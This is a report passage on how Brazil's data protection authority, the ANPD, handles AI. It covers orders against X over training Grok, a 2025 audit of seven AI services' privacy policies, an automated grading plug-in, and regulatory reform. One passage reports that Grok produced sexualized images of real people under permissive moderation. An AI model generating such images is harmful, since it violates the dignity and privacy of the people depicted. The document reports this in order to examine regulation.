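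In December the ANPD ordered X to stop training on the data of users under 18 and gave it five days to comply. According to MLex's *Brazil's ANPD orders X to stop processing minors' data* (2024), X also had to switch off the data-sharing option for these users and clarify whether its privacy impact assessments applied to Brazil. Brownpipe's *ANPD determina adequações ao X sobre proteção de dados pessoais no Brasil*, a summary on a company blog, adds that X had to exclude private accounts and messages. X also had to replace phrases such as "for any purpose" in its terms with specific purposes.

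The order against X let the company continue training on adults' public posts, unlike the first order against Meta. It resembled the compromise that the ANPD had reached with Meta in August. Ireland's regulator went further with X, which agreed to permanently stop training on the personal data in European users' public posts.

X told the ANPD that it had taken precautions against risks including memorization, in which a model repeats parts of its training data, and model inversion, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct those data from the model. X's safety team rated the overall risks as minimal. In January 2026 the ANPD (2026) pointed out that the precautions covered only text, because Grok could not generate video or audio when the agency asked. By then Grok was producing sexualized images of real people, and the ANPD suspected that X had underestimated the risks. The ANPD has not announced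 a final decision on whether X may train Grok on its users' posts.

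## The 2025 audit of seven AI services and the regulator since then

The ANPD's orders against Meta and X each dealt with one company's training plans. In *IA Generativa e LGPD* (April 2025), Belli and colleagues compared what seven AI services told Brazilians about their data. They limited the audit to duties they considered basic and undisputed, so it did not depend on harder questions, such as whether legitimate interest can justify scraping.

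The audit covered the consumer AI apps with the most downloads in the first ten days after launch, plus Meta AI, the AI brand Brazilians recognized most. Prepaid mobile plans are the main way 78 percent of Brazilians get online. These plans typically don't charge for the data Meta's apps use, so many people can use Meta AI more cheaply than its competitors.

Five researchers separately read each service's privacy policy and related pages, and answered 14 yes-or-no questions based on the LGPD and the ANPD's rules. The table shows the total scores and the answers to four of the questions.

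| Service | Criteria met (of 14) | Names its data protection officer | Lists all data subjects' rights | Mentions scraping or public data | Gives a legal basis for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Claude | 11 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta AI | 11 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT | 9 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copilot | 8 | No | No | No | No |
| Grok | 6 | No | No | Yes | No |
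| DeepSeek | 5 | No | No | No | No |

The only criteria that all seven services met were having a privacy policy, identifying the controller and saying what types of data they processed. Grok and DeepSeek did not offer their policies in Portuguese. In 2022, a Rio de Janeiro court had ordered Telegram to offer its policy in Portuguese, under consumer law.

The results were also poor on transfers abroad, which matter because foreign companies run all seven services. The LGPD allows such transfers only through the mechanisms in Article 33, and the ANPD's 2024 rules require a company to name the destination countries. Six policies mentioned transfers, but no service gave both the mechanism and the countries. Claude's policy identified only a mechanism, while those of Gemini, Meta AI and DeepSeek named only countries. Grok's documents did have a clause on transfers, but it was in an addendum for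 people in the European Union. Meta had also given Europeans information in 2024 that it did not give Brazilians.

### How much the scores prove

Belli and his co-authors argue that companies cannot blame these failures on gaps in the law or a lack of guidance from the ANPD, because the duties are clear and cheap to fulfill. They see strong signs of "pro forma" compliance. They leave the causes to future research, but suggest that the ANPD may need to act more forcefully in guiding companies, interpreting the law and imposing penalties.

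The first part of this argument is convincing, especially on data protection officers. The ANPD's rules on them, finished in July 2024, require a company to publish its officer's full name. If it uses another company as its officer, it must name both that company and the person responsible. Nine months later, five of the seven services still named nobody.

Some of the 14 criteria are more open to dispute than others, though. Article 9 of the LGPD, which lists what a controller must tell people, does not mention the legal basis. A company must have a legal basis for scraping, but it could argue that it does not have to publish that basis. Article 46 requires companies to take security measures but not to describe them in public. The audit's benchmark for those measures was a non-binding ANPD guide for small businesses. Without these two criteria, the services would rank in the same order,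 and none would get full marks.

The audit also counts some omissions more than once. Grok lost three points for not telling Brazilians about data transfers abroad, and Copilot and DeepSeek each lost two for not mentioning scraping. To correct for this, one can group the 14 criteria into their eight main topics and award a point only when a service meets every part of a topic. Gemini, Claude and Meta AI then score five out of eight, ChatGPT and Copilot four, and Grok and DeepSeek two. The double counting therefore exaggerates some gaps between services, but the overall pattern remains without it.

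The equal weighting is a bigger problem. A service gets as much credit for listing an email address for its data protection officer as for stating a legal basis for scraping the web, although the woman in Recife would probably care far more about the legal basis. The researchers also didn't assess whether a stated legal basis was valid, so Meta AI got the point even though the ANPD had questioned Meta's basis for AI training the year before.

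A high score therefore doesn't mean that a company treats personal data well. In July 2025, Dataconomy's *How AI platforms rank on data privacy in 2025* (2025) reported that Incogni, a company that sells data-removal services, had ranked Meta AI, Gemini and Copilot at the bottom. Incogni looked at how much data the services collected and whether users could keep their prompts out of training, neither of which was among the audit's 14 criteria. But it also rated these three the least transparent, which does conflict with the audit's joint top scores for Meta AI and Gemini. The two rankings probably agree most on DeepSeek, which did poorly in both.

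Belli and his co-authors do not report how often the five researchers disagreed or how they settled their differences. The omission matters little for checking whether a policy exists, but more for judging whether it lists people's rights prominently enough.

### A machine repeats the exercise

Belli's center has since tried to automate the audit. An unsigned text from the center, *Avaliação Automatizada de Políticas de Privacidade de Empresas de IA* (2026), describes a browser plug-in that finds a website's privacy policy and uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade it "yes", "partial" or "no" on each of 23 criteria. The new criteria cover matters the 2025 audit left out, such as the use of sensitive data in training and the legal basis for training on users' conversations.

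Automation is attractive because the policies change often. The center counted 15 changes to Copilot's policy between February 2024 and December 2025. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's policy in June 2025 and again in February 2026, so the audit's score for ChatGPT applies to a version that is no longer in force.

The researchers ran the plug-in five times on each of the seven services' policies and measured agreement between the runs on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.80 for Grok's policy, 0.61 for Claude's, and between 0.46 and 0.52 for the other five. Agreement with the center's human reviewers, on a similar scale that penalizes near misses less, ranged from 0.51 to 0.73. The researchers call these levels satisfactory, which seems generous for a tool that often changes its answers about the same document. The plug-in could help the ANPD decide which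 policies to read first, but it could not support a fine. The researchers want it to complement human review.

The plug-in's answers differed most from the human reviewers' on whether a policy named its data protection officer. They differed for all seven services, although this was supposed to be one of the objective criteria. In ChatGPT's case, the plug-in apparently found an email address and missed the officer's name further down. OpenAI's policy did not name its officer at the time of the 2025 audit, so this is some progress, but there is no evidence showing whether the ANPD, the 2023 petition or the audit contributed to the change.

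Adding up the plug-in's grades puts Claude first with 19 points out of 23. DeepSeek, which came last in 2025, is third with 17, and Gemini falls from joint first to sixth with 15.5. These rankings do not show that DeepSeek has overtaken Gemini, because the criteria, the grading scale and the grader all changed. The center also did not publish the human scores alongside the machine's, so nobody can use them to measure progress since 2025.

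### From authority to agency

The audit called for stronger enforcement when others were also asking for a different kind of regulator. The early 2025 book chapter that used ChatGPT as its case study called for substantial reform of the ANPD, though its abstract gives no details. Belli's 2022 paper provides a more specific standard by identifying the regulator's main weaknesses as a small staff, little technical expertise and limited independence.

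The government has done a good deal to make the ANPD more independent. In September 2025 it turned the ANPD into a regulatory agency by provisional measure, a presidential act that takes effect at once but needs Congress's approval to last. According to Biometric Update's *Brazil data regulator gets agency status just in time for age verification*, this gave the ANPD the same status as the regulators for energy, health and telecommunications. Rodrigues and Carrara (2026), in *ANPD como agência reguladora marca amadurecimento da proteção de dados*, argue that the change expands the ANPD's capacity to enforce the law and makes data protection a permanent public policy. But IAPP's *ANPD becomes regulatory agency* notes that other Brazilian agencies with formal autonomy have been slow, bureaucratic or captured by political interests.

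Particle News' *Brazil's Chamber approves measure making ANPD an autonomous regulator*, a news summary, reports that the reform creates a new career with 200 data protection specialists. That is nearly three times the ANPD's staff in 2022, but the agency can fill the posts only once the government authorizes the money. The summary also gives an estimated cost of R$5.11 million a year. This is about R$2,100 a month for each specialist, so it can hardly include their full salaries.

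The ANPD buys some of its expertise from outside. Queiroz (2026), in *ANPD paga R$ 82,8 mil por consultoria para estudos*, found five individual consulting contracts worth R$82,846.72 each, for studies on AI, children, digital advertising and the processing of data by technology platforms. The contracts run through a United Nations Development Programme project to which the agency has transferred R$5.44 million. Candidates needed a doctorate, but not necessarily in the field of the work. These subjects are central to the ANPD's work, and much of the knowledge will leave with the consultants, although hiring a consultant for a single study can make sense.

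The agency seems to recognize the problem. In September 2026, Lobato (2026) reported in *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias* that the agency was building its own AI center, with equipment and training for staff. Lucas Anjos, the superintendent in charge, said that AI was already among the main concerns of the inspection and regulation teams, regardless of what happened to the AI bills in Congress. The center could ease the shortage of technical staff that Belli pointed out in 2022.

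But the ANPD now also has to enforce ECA Digital, a law on protecting children online. It must coordinate measures under that law with the telecommunications regulator and the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, according to Baker McKenzie's *Brazil data protection authority becomes a regulatory agency and assumes new responsibilities*. In a 2026 case document, the ANPD also refers to a new decree on the duties of online services, including AI-based ones, to protect women. Officials told MLex that stricter enforcement of the children's law was not likely before 2027 (*Brazil's ANPD unlikely to enforce ECA Digital violations until 2027*, 2026). If the agency needs that long to step up enforcement of a law that Congress has just entrusted to it, it may take even longer to act on incomplete privacy policies.

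The ANPD may also lose some influence to the Ministry of Justice. Costa (2026) reports in *Setor de tecnologia teme esvaziamento da ANPD na regulação das big techs* that a new initiative by the ministry has made technology companies worry that different parts of the government will compete to set the rules for digital platforms. The companies' preference for the ANPD could mean that they find it predictable or lenient.

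### What the agency has done about AI

The clearest improvement is in how the ANPD investigates. In 2023 it opened its ChatGPT case after reading press reports of a data leak. In January 2026 it received complaints about sexualized images from Grok, including one from the presidency's digital policy secretariat, and noted that they matched what its own inspectors had found by repeatedly testing the chatbot. *Boletim Cybernews* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm TozziniFreire, attributes the images' spread to Grok's more permissive moderation.

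Testing a chatbot reveals things that reading its privacy policy can't. A company could meet all 14 of the audit's criteria and still run a service that alters photos of strangers to undress them on request. However, sexualized images are relatively easy for a regulator to act against, because anyone can see them and almost nobody defends them. An inspector can't tell from Grok's answers whether X had a valid legal basis for training on a particular post, so the agency still depends largely on what the company tells it about that.

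The ANPD has also set up a regulatory sandbox, a program in which companies test new AI systems under its supervision. Three companies took part in the first cycle. The ANPD's report describes Metatext's security platform for AI agents, Synapse AI's system for managing railway passenger flows and Prevvine's medical language models for Brazil. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) notes that the report, published in July 2026, found room for improvement in areas including security, transparency and anonymization. The sandbox probably gives the ANPD's staff useful experience, but companies that volunteer for supervision are rarely the ones that most need it, and none of the three runs a general-purpose chatbot like those in the audit.

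Progress on rules has been slower. The consultation on AI that closed in January 2025 also covered data subjects' rights, good practices and governance, according to the ANPD. No binding rule on AI training appears to have followed. In May 2026 the ANPD's regulation department proposed asking the public what should go on the agency's regulatory agenda for 2027 and 2028, according to an ANPD note. Companies can still fairly say that the regulator has not told them when legitimate interest allows them to train on public posts.

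### The AI bill

Bill 2338/2023 would give the ANPD a larger role in AI if it passes. According to Legal 500 (2026), the Senate's version would ban some uses of AI, regulate high-risk ones, give rights to the people affected and require companies to assess risks in advance. It would also create a national system for AI regulation and governance. Under the December 2024 text from the National Congress (2024), this system could set simplified rules in some cases to promote Brazilian technology, and the law would not apply to AI that people use privately and for no economic purpose.

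In December 2025 the government sent Congress a complementary bill that would establish the system and formally make the ANPD its coordinator, according to TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026). The separate bill was probably a legal precaution, since under Brazil's constitution only the president can propose bills on the structure of the executive branch. MLex's *ANPD supports Brazilian government’s AI bill, outlines governance plans* reports that Iagê Zendron Miola, then an ANPD director and now its interim president, supported the proposal.

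This would fit Belli's 2022 position, but the ANPD would have to coordinate AI policy across the government while still looking for money to fill its new posts. Without more staff, it could have even less time for individual petitions.

The bill has made little progress in the Chamber of Deputies, which received it in March 2025. The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, and the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, agreed to hold a vote on 27 May 2026, but it did not take place. In June, Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that Motta wanted to reach an understanding with the Senate first. By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Senado Notícias reported in *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação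 da IA é analisada* (2026) that the bill was still in the Chamber on 1 October, with 37 other proposals attached to it.

No vote on it is known as of early December. On 3 December the Chamber passed a separate competition bill to stop large platforms from favoring their own products, and that bill now goes to the Senate. Vilanova (2026), in *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil*, describes it as a step toward regulating big technology companies.

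Startupi calls the delay a "regulatory vacuum" for companies. This is true of some matters that only the AI bill would cover, but Belli has always argued that there is no such vacuum for personal data. In August 2026 the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a separate proposal, Bill 6706/25, which would amend Brazil's main internet law to state that data protection rules also apply to data used by AI systems, according to Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial* (2026).

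If Belli is right, this bill would change little for personal data. Companies might even cite it to defend their past conduct, arguing that Congress would not have needed to add the rule if it had already existed. That argument would be weak, because legislatures often restate a rule to remove doubt, and the ANPD had already used the LGPD to stop Meta and X from training on some personal data.
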